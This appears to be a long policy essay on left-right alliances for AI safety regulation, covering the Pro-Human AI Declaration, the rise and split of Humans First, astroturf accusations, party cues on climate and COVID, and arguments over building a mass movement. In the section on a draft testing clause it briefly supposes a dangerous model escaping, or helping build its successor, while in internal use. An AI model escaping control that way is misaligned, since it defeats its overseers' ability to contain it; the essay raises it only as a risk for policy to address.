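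Liberals helped, mostly out of public view. The Open Society Institute, a liberal foundation, managed a coalition of left and right that lobbied for the Second Chance Act, a 2008 law that helps released prisoners return to their communities. The coalition brokered a compromise on money for religious organisations, an issue that might otherwise have defeated the bill. It had no public name, and members chose which initiatives to join. Dagan told New America, the think tank that published the report, that the two camps kept their cooperation discreet "to avoid tainting the credibility of the activists".

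Schoenfeld doubts that the conversion went as deep as the book suggests. Dagan and Teles had mainly interviewed conservatives who had already changed their minds, she writes, and she found in her own research in Florida that the new thinking had spread unevenly. She also sees a drawback for liberals in calling prisons a bad investment. If everyone does so, nobody has to discuss the harm prisons did, and the argument strengthens a hostility to public spending that makes it harder to help former prisoners. Campaigners on AI could face a similar problem, because winning over conservatives by saying that safe AI will keep America strong may also strengthen the case for racing China.

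There are two more reasons to be careful with the comparison. The reform in Texas came 31 years after Colson founded his ministry, and few people who fear superintelligence think they have that long. Crime had also fallen steeply, and by the early 2000s far fewer voters called it the country's main problem, so a Republican could change position without much risk. Campaigners on AI are trying to build agreement while AI is becoming a more prominent issue. One advantage they have is that neither party has spent thirty years winning elections on AI, as Republicans had on crime.

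### One clause for a union, a church and a security hawk

Suppose a researcher wants a law that makes companies test powerful AI models before releasing them, and she hopes to recruit a hospital workers' union, a church and a conservative who works on national security.

The union officer has seen hospitals install software that nobody outside the vendor had checked. When it fails, patients get hurt and her members get the blame, so she likes the idea of independent tests. But a model that passes every safety test can still replace her members, and may do so sooner because hospitals trust it. She also needs bargaining rights to protect her members' jobs.

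The pastor worries about a lonely teenager talking to a chatbot that imitates affection. Faith leaders discussed this at a conference in New Orleans in January 2026. Richardson, in *Keep the Future Human*, reports that participants saw vulnerability, love and community, as well as reason, as part of what makes someone a person, and warned that systems which mimic intimacy can erode people's sense of worth. Tests could identify a chatbot that encourages suicide, but they couldn't settle the pastor's other objection, that even a perfectly well-behaved chatbot is a poor substitute for a friend.

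Conservatives worry that a model might help a terrorist design a bioweapon or help a hostile state shut down the power grid, and they want to know whether it could before it goes on sale. They will resist anything that keeps new models from the armed forces or publishes the models' weaknesses where China can read them. They may also suspect that a new federal agency would soon be inspecting private employers.

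The researcher's first draft reads: "To prevent human extinction and mass unemployment, a new federal agency must license AI models." Everyone can find something in it to reject. The pastor never said he believed in extinction, and the conservative objects to the agency and to the mention of unemployment. So she takes out the reasons, then the agency, and lists the dangers that each partner named:

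> No company may release one of the most powerful AI models until independent testers have checked it for grave dangers. The checks must cover help with weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, encouragement of self-harm, and failures that could injure patients or workers. The testers must publish their findings, except for details that would help an attacker.

All three could probably sign that. The conservative gets the first two dangers and the exception for secrets, the pastor gets self-harm, and the union gets injuries and a published report. Each would agree to leave the others' items in without having to care about them.

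The clause still leaves most of the difficult choices to others. It doesn't define "most powerful", the point on which Governor Newsom attacked SB 1047, or specify who pays the testers. Worst of all, it requires only a check, so a company could release a model that had failed. The researcher will also notice that the clause applies only to release, although a dangerous model could escape, or help to build its successor, while still inside the company. Extending the clause to models in internal use would address what she fears most, but her partners have less reason to want that, and the conservative may think it would slow down American research.

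According to TechCrunch's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen*, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute thinks child safety is the most likely way to establish pre-release tests for AI, which legislators could later extend to wider risks. He compares these tests to drug approval, where a company has to show that its product is safe enough before selling it. Because he has said this publicly, a parents' group that joins him can find out that he hopes the tests will extend beyond child safety.

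### Two agreements in Congress

Left and right in Congress agreed on catastrophic risk before anybody organised a popular campaign about it. In 2022 Rob Portman, a Republican senator, and Gary Peters, a Democratic one, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. Congress passed a version of it that December as part of the annual defence bill. The act requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess the risk over the next 30 years from threats such as nuclear war, severe pandemics, asteroid strikes and dangerous new technologies, and to plan for the survival of civilians.

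The bill was bipartisan in the old sense, in that Portman and Peters were the senior members of their parties on the same committee and few voters heard about it. It was also fairly detailed, which suggests that detail alone doesn't divide partners. The law required officials to write assessments and plans, and no company had to change a product because of it. Agreement tends to weaken when a clause would harm one partner's interests.

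House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into President Trump's tax and spending bill, and the Senate considered its own version. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted states to be able to protect children, and to protect musicians from AI copying their voices. Many Democrats wanted states to regulate the industry because Congress hadn't, and Republican governors objected to Washington overriding their laws. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

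The senators agreed less than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. More importantly, the senators only had to agree to delete a clause. A Democrat who wanted strict rules on hiring software and a Republican who wanted none could both vote to leave the matter to the states. The victory was also incomplete. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* notes that when Congress wouldn't stop the states from regulating, Trump tried to stop them by executive order that December.

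### A sentence, a declaration and a letter

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last at least until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists signatories who would struggle to agree on much else, including Bannon, former national security adviser Susan Rice, five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry, and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical and early Trump supporter.

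The sentence gives no reason for the ban, and its two conditions let people with opposite hopes sign it. Someone who wants superintelligence in ten years can expect scientists and the public to accept it eventually, while someone who thinks it an offence against God can expect that they never will. Neither has to say who would decide that a consensus existed, or how anyone would enforce the ban in China.

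The institute sought agreement on a longer statement at its January conference. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes about 90 people arriving at a Marriott in New Orleans without knowing who else had been invited. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, progressives who had drafted Sanders to run for president, and commentators from Trump's movement. They agreed on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which the institute published in March 2026. It has 33 principles under five themes: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrations of power, protecting the human experience, human agency and liberty, and holding companies responsible.

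The organisers deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute told Nguyen that companies' interests had dominated other conferences because of their size and money. Excluding them protected the text from companies hoping to profit from its details, which Yandle calls bootleggers, but it also meant that nobody there would have had to carry out the principles or could explain which were impractical.

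Joe Allen, who had covered AI for Bannon's programme, compared the issue to poison in the water supply, which most people oppose whatever their party. Even the least popular principle was approved by 94% of attendees, but the organisers had chosen the guests. The conference edition of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* lists about a hundred names, including a dozen of the institute's own staff, several people from AI safety groups such as MIRI and PauseAI, and Beatrice Fihn, who led ICAN during its campaign for the nuclear ban treaty. Only a handful came from plainly conservative bodies, two of them from the Heritage Foundation.

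The endorsers gave varied reasons, as the theory would predict. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies said that Silicon Valley and the government were engaged in a "transhumanist project" to replace people and their families (Hardin, 2026, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*). Alan Minsky, who runs the Progressive Democrats of America, told Nguyen about inequality and companies that put profit before basic protection. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, gave a tactical reason, saying that her union could push for child safety by itself but that lawmakers would feel more pressure if other unions, religious groups and some political opponents joined in.

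In May 2026 conservatives made the case to other conservatives, much as Colson had. More than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon, sent him a letter asking for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous AI models before companies deploy them. Humans First, which had begun that March as a meeting of left and right, organised the letter. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the signers compared powerful AI to nuclear systems and aviation, and warned that it could help with bioweapons, break-ins to critical infrastructure and manipulation of financial markets. They also called AI executives "unelected elites" and appealed to "America First". A progressive could support nearly everything the letter asked for even if they disliked nearly all of the signers' reasons.

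That language suited its audience. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), in which a former official applies Yandle's theory to several administrations, finds that the moral arguments that win can change dramatically from one administration to the next. But well-chosen language doesn't guarantee success. Later that week, according to Democracy Now!, Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI, reportedly after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks warned him about it. Bannon could vouch for AI rules among Trump's supporters, but the executives also had access to the president.

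### What does a signature commit anyone to?

The Pro-Human AI Declaration is designed to require very little agreement among its signers. They agree only with the "spirit" of its principles, so a person can sign while opposing several of them. The Future of Life Institute first told reporters that the AFL-CIO had signed, then had to correct this because the signatory was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body.

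In a supplemental statement printed with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the Tech Institute supported the declaration's spirit and affirmed its five headings, but did not repeat the principle that governments should prohibit superintelligence for now. It then listed eight demands of its own, including stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection and a say for workers in AI research. It also warned against conceding that AI adoption was inevitable. A legislator would be wrong to conclude from this statement that American unions had endorsed a ban on superintelligence.

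More than 900 people and 313 organisations have now signed, including Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and went on to lead AI work at Microsoft. The organisers kept industry out of the drafting, but Suleyman still agreed with the spirit of the text.

The signatures still have some value. Conservatives who see Bannon's name learn that they can worry about AI without joining the left, and progressives who see Weingarten's learn that they can do so without joining the right. Both names are a kind of party cue, although neither comes from official party leadership. Signers may also find it easier to contact each other when a bill appears. But legislators can't tell from the list which of the 33 principles a signer would spend money on or defend against their own side.

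The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) describes a survey of 1,004 likely voters that the institute commissioned in February 2026. Respondents chose between opposing statements. Eighty per cent chose human control with strong limits over fast, lightly regulated AI, and 69% wanted a prohibition on superintelligence until someone proved it safe. Support was only 11 points lower for the ban than for the broad principle, but respondents didn't have to give anything up to get either one.

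The demand for testing shows how support shrinks among those who do have something to give up. The declaration's signers back tests for chatbots, and some Trump administration officials support testing and evaluating models. Axios reports that even those officials had backed away from having the government approve models. The next step would be to bar companies from releasing models that fail, and then to regulate models they haven't released. Each step protects more people from catastrophic risk and costs companies more, which gives them more reason to look for a coalition member who might settle for less.

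A coalition can stay loosely organised, as the one behind the Second Chance Act did, so that a member who rejects one bill can still support the next. Some AI campaigners have built a more visible coalition. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, co-founded by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, has more than 50 member organisations, a chief executive and a programme that runs from policy to designing AI systems. Its public name makes it easier for reporters and donors to find, but a conservative member may have to answer for what a progressive member says under that name. The prison reformers avoided this problem by staying anonymous.

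By September 2026 the partners were willing to appear together, and the Future of Life Institute announced a "Pro-Human Assembly" with Sanders, Bannon and Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic over safety fears. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, lists other planned speakers, including Blackburn, a Catholic archbishop, the head of the National Association of Evangelicals and Greg Casar, the progressive congressman who introduced a ban on superintelligence with Sanders that month. Their hopes for the day differed. Weingarten wanted politicians to make safety as important as innovation, and pointed to an agreement between teachers' unions and Microsoft on protecting students' data.

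Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after talking to a chatbot, wanted Congress to protect children from both social media and AI. She told Curi that parents would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act. Legislators often offer such trades, and signers of a list of shared principles can't use it to decide which principle to give up.

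## Why do cross-political alliances break?

An alliance can break up while its members still want the same law. Humans First, an American group that campaigns on AI, held conservatives and progressives together for about a month in spring 2026 before it split. The people who have publicly explained the split don't blame a disagreement over policy.

### A month with two wings

The idea came from Joe Allen, the writer who had covered AI for Steve Bannon's programme. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, Allen had summed up his beliefs as "Humans First" by May 2025. He never shared the AI safety field's fear of collective ruin, but he thought its warnings could start a social movement. That summer he began discussing such a movement with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety.

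In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the new group in California. The Center also lent it money, to be repaid from donations. Amy Kremer led the conservative wing. She was an early leader of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009, and a co-founder of Women for Trump. She also helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, though she took no part in the attack. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had organised events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, led the left wing.

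According to Spitfire News, Humans First launched publicly in March and held at least nine town halls that month. It asked politicians to refuse money from 11 AI companies and their largest investors. In Florida, Kremer took a group to the House speaker's office to demand a vote on a bill that would require a parent's permission for children to open accounts with chatbot companions.

The trouble for Humans First started during a meeting of 50 to 75 people in a Manhattan church. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that half an hour into the meeting, David Sacks, then still at the White House, shared an essay attacking the group. His post got more than 21 million views, and Elon Musk shared it, calling the essay "troubling". The essay, *Astroturf and EA Dollars* by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel in The Dossier, argued that effective altruists had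 built Humans First to persuade conservatives to back a plan for censoring AI.

About a month later, Humans First announced that Kremer would be its chair and that it would work only with conservatives. Its progressive staff would "spin out" into a separate organisation. Allen left because he wanted the group to stay nonpartisan. McCoy helped set up the new left-wing organisation and then left too. In August, the left-wing organisation still had not announced a director.

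### Why the wings parted

Kremer said in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that the joint group had been a great idea in theory, but left and right work differently and even use different words. She told Transformer that a movement's members have to trust its leaders, and official ties to the other side made this harder. Her people had wanted Trump to win, while McCoy's had wanted Harris.

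Transformer gives more weight to the attacks on the group's funding. Few people made them, but those few included Sacks and Marc Andreessen, who could reach the president, and Trump has often distrusted groups that are friendly with Democrats. Schachtel took the split as a confession, writing in The Dossier that the same donors would now run two organisations, one for each audience, with Kremer as "window dressing".

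Kremer's and Transformer's explanations are compatible, because her followers had more reason to doubt her once the president's friends were telling them that she worked for the left. The timing fits, although the alliance might have split anyway. Schachtel's explanation fits less well, because if the founders had planned the split, they would probably not have lost both Allen and the leader of the left half within months.

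The left also had reasons for unease. Spitfire News describes a liberal-leaning Manhattan audience that heard from three organisers with left-wing backgrounds while Allen sat silently in a back corner. Nearly everyone raised a hand when asked if they worried about mass surveillance. Yet the Florida bill the group supported would probably make adults upload identity documents to prove their age. The article also notes that Trump's administration would enforce any new federal law, and officials such as Governor Ron DeSantis would enforce any state law.

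Members of an alliance, then, lose some standing with their own side for working with the other. Signing a declaration does little damage, since signers share only a page of text. Humans First asked conservatives and progressives to share a name, a budget and a staff, so each side had to answer for the other every day. Kremer also had more to lose than McCoy, because she could lose her standing with a president she had supported for a decade, and McCoy had no such standing. The conservatives who turned against mass imprisonment had avoided much of this damage by keeping their work with liberals out of public view.

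### Protests in 42 states

After organising the May letter to Trump, Humans First turned to data centres. In June it announced a day of protest for 18 July with at least 13 rallies, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). On the day there were 142 rallies in 42 states, according to the French report *142 manifestations contre les centres de données IA ont eu lieu*.

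No national turnout figure was available that day, and the group's spokesman, Chris Barron, said it was still counting. Transformer saw more than 30 protesters at Kenilworth, New Jersey, in wildfire smoke and heavy rain. Fox News reviewed footage of five other protests and found them sparsely attended. If 30 had been typical, about 4,300 people would have turned out nationwide. That would be a small turnout for a national day of protest, although the group had organized protests in a large number of towns for one only four months old.

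The local organisers had mixed politics. The Straits Times' *US data centre protests go national as backlash grows* mentions a first-time activist in Texas who called herself a "political nomad" and a left-leaning man in the California desert. Kremer opposed moratoriums like the one in New York. She instead wanted developers to be open about their plans, protect water and health, and keep their promises, but none of those demands would stop a company from training a dangerous model.

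### Was Humans First astroturf?

An astroturf campaign is presented as spontaneous and local, but its organisers or funders are hidden. Conservative media kept calling Humans First astroturf, or implying it, after the group had dropped its left wing. In June, Berrien's *Fake MAGA?* pointed out that the group used Action Network, a platform marketed to progressives. In July, a Fox News review by Schmad (2026) found that Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists had helped with the protests. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) repeated the review's findings, including that incorporation records listed Center for AI Safety staff as the first employees of Humans First.

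The money reached Humans First indirectly. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, funds Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving gave the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024, according to Transformer, which it also funds. The Center then made its loan to Humans First. In August the group had not repaid the loan, and Kremer would not say how large it was.

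Kremer replied that Moskovitz had given the Center nothing for several years, that Humans First had never taken his money, and that the group was already independent when she joined. Humans First may have been legally independent, since it was a separate company. But members of the Center had helped look for a conservative to lead it, and Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, had recommended Kremer. The Center said that the less influence effective altruism had on AI safety, the better.

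The charge is partly right about how the group began. The Dossier reported that the group's website did not name its founders, which is a poor start for a movement of "everyday people". However, organisers told both NBC News and Spitfire News about the Center's role when reporters asked in March, so they were not keeping it secret.

The charge that Humans First is a secret left-wing operation is wrong about the protesters, at least in Kenilworth. Residents there had been opposing a local data centre at council meetings before they joined the national day of protest, and most of those who spoke to Transformer knew little about Humans First beyond its name. The Green Party's involvement isn't good evidence for the charge either, because Humans First listed a Green Party chapter as an organiser on its own website, which a secret left-wing operation would be unlikely to do. Axios' *AI scrambles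 the political map* reports that Barron answered complaints about anti-Trump signs by saying that Trump's movement had grown by converting people.

The accusers had interests too. By the summer Schachtel was advising the Innovation Council, a political committee set up with Sacks's approval to promote the president's AI agenda, and Townhall's article reproduced the council's posts. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups have done much to spread the story that donors bought the warnings about AI. He concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to warn the public.

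Hidden or distant funding can discredit real support because outsiders can't easily separate the two. A voter who hears about the loan cannot check whether the people in Kenilworth meant what they said. When the funding is distant, even the leader may be unable to explain it. Kremer said she had not known what effective altruism was until a couple of months earlier. When Reagan blamed foreign agents for the nuclear freeze, its supporters could point to the lack of evidence. Humans First could not fully rebut the charge against it, because part of the charge was true. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) was by September making a similar charge against other organisations that warn about AI.

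### How climate change became a party badge

Party cues can break an alliance even when its funding raises no concerns. Once party leaders take a side on a danger, voters' views about it become a sign of party loyalty, and a conservative who disagrees with the party is expected to explain why.

In 1997 Gallup found that about half of each party's supporters thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. The parties now disagree even more about how much it matters. Medill on the Hill reports that 71% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans consider climate change a high priority. Yet NCSE's *Are younger Republicans warming up to climate change?* reports that 73% of Americans said in a 2025 survey that it was happening. Widespread belief that a problem exists therefore doesn't guarantee cross-party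 support for acting on it.

Republicans seem to have turned against climate science partly because the politicians who kept urging them to accept it were Democrats. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986. They used software to measure what party leaders were saying about the climate in the news. Scepticism moved with those messages, especially the ones from Democrats. Companies and think tanks that spread doubt about the science, which many people blame, may also have contributed.

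Two series that rise and fall together might share some other cause, so Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans, which supported the same conclusion. The participants came from an online marketplace for small jobs, so they may not have been typical voters. An essay by the Breakthrough Institute similarly argues that conservatives heard about the dangers of climate change overwhelmingly from politicians whose commitments were the opposite of their own.

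Political leaders can't turn every belief into a mark of party loyalty. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared two subjects on which American conservatives often reject the scientific consensus. How much political news they took in was perhaps the best predictor of their doubts about climate change, but it made no difference to their views on evolution. This is likely because religious people can draw their views on evolution from their faith, without guidance from politicians. Few people have an equally deep source of beliefs about climate change.

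### Pandemics after 2020

COVID-19 divided the parties much faster. In mid-March 2020, Pew Research Center found that 59% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans saw the outbreak as a major threat to Americans' health. By July the figures were 85% and 46%, so concern rose in both parties, but the gap grew from 26 points to 39. In the autumn of 2021, the health research group KFF found that about nine in ten Democrats and six in ten Republicans had received at least one vaccine dose.

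Cues from party leaders explain only part of the partisan divide over Covid-19. The virus struck some large Democratic cities first, so Democrats had more to fear in the spring of 2020. But an experiment that Sophia Pink and colleagues published in 2021 found that cues do have an effect. Unvaccinated Republicans who saw Republican leaders endorse the vaccine were about seven percentage points more willing to get vaccinated than those who saw Democratic leaders endorse it.

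Leaders may also be unable to reverse a cue they have given their supporters. Trump's own administration had paid for the rapid development of the COVID-19 vaccines, but when he told a rally in Alabama in August 2021 to get vaccinated, some of the crowd booed.

The division has since spread to policy on future pandemics. In 2025 the Trump administration ordered limits on dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which can make a virus more harmful or infectious, and later cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines. A researcher who fears engineered pandemics might well want both strict limits on the research and more money for vaccines. Those two policies now draw their support from different parties, which makes it hard to build a coalition for both.

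### Is AI going the same way?

Trump published six posts about AI on 14 September 2026, just after the AI employees' warnings and a call from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for companies to slow down. He called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, "even wilder" than the Russia investigation or "the Global Warming Scam", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and clever president.

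Trump also presented the warnings about AI to his supporters as partisan. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he accused Democrats of stoking the panic, and The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* adds that he compared it to his two impeachments. A Republican who worried about AI could now appear to side with the people who had tried to remove him from office. RedState's *Trump* (2026) relayed his message to conservative readers and suggested that China might be behind the alarm, though it also asked whether the critics had a point.

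Later that month, as governments tried to draft a global agreement on restricting AI, Trump rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control". These were clear party cues, but Republicans were also hearing others.

The Irish Times' *Maga base exasperated as Trump embraces AI* describes dissent among Republicans over Trump's support for AI. Bannon joined Bernie Sanders in demanding a pause. Mike Rogers, whom Trump had endorsed for the Senate in Michigan, said AI development must slow down. Ken Paxton, Trump's choice in Texas, promised to make AI companies liable for breaches of child safety. DeSantis had pushed for state regulation against the White House's wishes. Kremer told a crowd in West Virginia that she was "not a sheep" and that it was all right for Republicans to speak out. Black Enterprise's *Trump Condemns Warnings From AI Experts As A ‘Sick Conspiracy’* (2026) reports that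 even the vice-president, JD Vance, said the administration wanted to regulate AI "smartly".

Some of this dissent has little to do with catastrophic risk. In a leaked memo, Trump's pollster Tony Fabrizio warned candidates that unqualified support for more data centres was "a losing position", but his advice concerned electricity bills and land. Candidates in close races also needed votes that November and may say less about AI now.

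Tesler's comparison suggests that Republicans' opinions on data centres and on the risk from superintelligence may diverge. People can see a data centre from the road and read their own electricity bills, so they don't need a party leader's cues to form an opinion. Few voters can judge the risk from superintelligence as directly, so they depend more on those cues. If so, Republicans will keep opposing local data centres whatever Trump says, while their views on extinction move towards his. The autumn polls are consistent with this, since a majority of Republicans opposed a data centre nearby but only a quarter saw a high risk of extinction, though the polls can't show that cues caused the difference.

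That autumn, views on AI were not yet a fixed marker of party identity. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by thezvi, quotes the pollster David Shor, who found large majorities in both parties for immediate government action on AI, even after his questions had raised the risk from China. In other polls, the parties' supporters had begun to move apart, as they had on climate. But well-known Republicans were contradicting their own president on AI, and climate campaigners had mostly lacked that kind of support.

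Campaigners tend to worry most about Trump, but they should also worry about their most prominent allies on the left if Merkley and Stecula are right. Sanders and Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence in the same month as Trump's posts, and a Republican who hears about the danger mainly from Sanders and Casar may dismiss it for that reason.

### What might hold an alliance together

Left and right can work for the same demand from separate organisations. This makes it less risky for them to work together, because Kremer, for example, doesn't have to defend the opinions of a progressive in a different organisation. The best evidence for this approach is the long effort on prisons, in which each camp persuaded its own side. Humans First is a poor test because it split into left and right only after the attack, and the left half had lost its leader by August.

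The Alliance for a Better Future was conservative-led from the start, so it had no left-wing faction to lose. It launched in March 2026 with parents who said chatbots had harmed their children, according to its *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026). By September it was running advertisements that praised Rogers's stand on AI. He had already taken that stand, so the advertisements are better evidence that such a group can reward a Republican for dissenting than that it can persuade one to dissent.

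Giving each party's committee a separate name helps little if both get their money from one group with undisclosed donors. Public First Action, which favours AI safeguards, funds a Democratic political committee and a Republican one. In April, Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that at least $5.5 million of this money came from donors the group would not name. Public First Action's opponents use the same legal structure to hide their donors, but Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top AI issue.

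Publishing accounts would answer the charge of secrecy, but there is little direct evidence that it would keep an alliance together, because few experiments on trust have tested funding disclosure. Openness can also give critics material, as when Schachtel based much of his case on incorporation papers and grant totals. Publishing accounts would not have satisfied Sacks, who objects to the regulation itself. It might satisfy conservatives who like the demand and want to know whom they are working for. Humans First could have told them in March who had lent the money, how much and on what terms. It disclosed only that there was a loan, and reporters were still asking about it five months later.

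Having leaders from each side is the approach with the strongest experimental support, from work on climate and vaccines, but those experiments measured opinions rather than whether a coalition survived. Kremer has standing among Republicans as a member of the party's national committee (Talcott, 2026, *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*). Nobody has measured whether she changes Republican minds, and people close to the administration told Axios that her group had no influence at the White House.

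The history that makes Kremer credible on the right also drives others away. Before the Kenilworth protest, progressives wrote to Renee Spaziani, the resident who helped organise it, worried that Humans First stood for things they hated. Spaziani, who belongs to neither side, learned about Kremer's part in the January 6 rally from a journalist that day. She replied that her focus was on the data centre, and both Democrats and Republicans joined the march. A local campaign may not need leaders from each side if a neighbour organises it and the demand is about one building. A campaign for a federal law has no organiser whom everyone knows personally, so it needs leaders from both sides, such as Kremer and McCoy, probably working in different offices.

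## Would a mass movement help or harm?

Some people who take AI risk seriously think campaigners shouldn't build a popular movement, even one with leaders from both parties. Anton Leicht made the fullest case for this in September 2025, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He argues that a movement would put AI safety's two assets at risk, the public's existing support for regulation and the credibility of the field's experts.

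### Leicht's objections and the replies

A movement needs a demand that stays the same, but useful AI policy keeps changing. Leicht argues that a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have had an unworkable demand by 2025. A think tank can drop an outdated threshold quickly, but people who joined a movement for its demand may see any change as betrayal. He points to the Brexit campaign, which united people with very different motives behind one demand. After the referendum, UKIP, a party that had campaigned for Brexit, could not rally those voters around other issues.

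Campaigners can avoid this problem by asking for something broad. Michaël Trazzi, who organised the Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco in March 2026, asked each company to commit to a pause if all the others did too. He didn't specify how a pause would work, which helped bring together a larger coalition, according to Understanding AI. Leicht objects that a vague demand lets politicians satisfy the crowd with a law that does little, and the House of Representatives did something similar with the nuclear freeze. A movement with a broad demand therefore still needs experts to write the bill, and its members have to trust those experts when they say a bill is worthless.

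Members also need to see that they are winning. Road safety campaigners could count deaths, so they could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits and still show that they were pursuing the same goal. But nobody can measure whether the risk of extinction has fallen. Leicht adds that some apparent victories could make things worse, as when a company stops releasing its most advanced models but keeps using them internally.

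Trazzi's earlier campaign illustrates the difficulty. In September 2025, he and another protester went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office, demanding that Google stop releasing models if everyone else agreed to stop. Four months later, a journalist asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other companies joined, and he replied, "I think so." Trazzi counts the strike as a success, but Hassabis's answer did not commit Google to anything.

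The nuclear campaigns suggest that a movement can survive this problem. Nobody could measure the risk of nuclear war either, so campaigners counted tests and warheads. AI campaigners could count treaties signed or inspectors admitted to data centres. Such measures can mislead, but members could at least use them to see whether governments were doing anything.

Leicht also expects related causes to take over the movement. He argues that anger at corporations, inequality and environmental damage attracts far more people than the technical case about loss of control, so campaigners would have to draw on that anger, and the newcomers would then set the agenda. He predicts an "everything bagel of populist commitments". Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that passionate people who understand the problem poorly would overwhelm such an alliance.

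Alexander McCoy, who led the left wing of Humans First, calls this outlook a kind of "anti-politics". He told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organised constituencies that show up will shape the law. If people who fear extinction stay away, legislators will leave their concerns out. John Sherman, the former television producer, accepts that campaigners will have to take "side roads" through jobs, children and data centres, and says that those who refuse to are stuck. PauseAI's fundraising appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, similarly argues that policymakers already hear good arguments about existential risk but face no constituency that cares about it. One small piece of evidence for this is the member of Congress's remark to Max Blair's contact that he needed to see concern from his constituents.

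McCoy is probably right that somebody will organise the public's anger, but he doesn't show that safety campaigners who join in will keep any influence over the result. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US has a more practical answer to the danger of capture, which is to welcome people whatever their reasons as long as they agree with the group's proposed solutions.

Leicht's most original objection is that organising can make real support look fake. A legislator who gets 5,000 calls cares mainly because they suggest that many more voters feel the same way. The calls are weaker evidence of that if a donor paid someone to find the callers. Leicht thinks the Senate removed the ban on state AI laws partly because senators believed the opposition was genuine. PauseAI also campaigned against the ban, but he says its role was too small compared with Steve Bannon's for the ban's supporters to exploit.

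McCoy's strategy of allying with existing constituencies is the best reply, because nobody can plausibly say that an AI safety donor created the nurses' union. He says AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it joins with groups that have power of their own. The reply is weaker for a new group whose members all joined through a campaign's website.

Finally, Leicht fears that the public will blame experts for the worst things protesters do. Few people know the arguments for AI safety, so a protest may be the first they hear of it, and opponents will present one reckless protester as typical. Shared funders make it easier to link the experts to the protesters. The usual reply is that people will get angry about AI whether or not experts organise them.

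### PauseAI, StopAI and Pull the Plug

The movement that Leicht warned about is still small. PauseAI, its largest international group, began in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. It wants a halt to the most advanced AI development and forbids its members to break the law. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that PauseAI's largest funder is the Future of Life Institute, whose open letter calling for a pause inspired the group's name. PauseAI says in its fundraising appeal that it has raised about $600,000 since 2023. Leading the Future, the industry's network of super PACs, has reported raising more than a hundred times as much.

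Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded StopAI in 2024 after splitting from PauseAI over tactics. They wanted to use civil disobedience, and Holly Elmore says she "kicked them out" of PauseAI. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares StopAI's approach to that of radical environmental groups such as Extinction Rebellion. Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters and later went to jail for allegedly defying a court order to keep away from OpenAI. A member of the group's legal team served a subpoena on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre.

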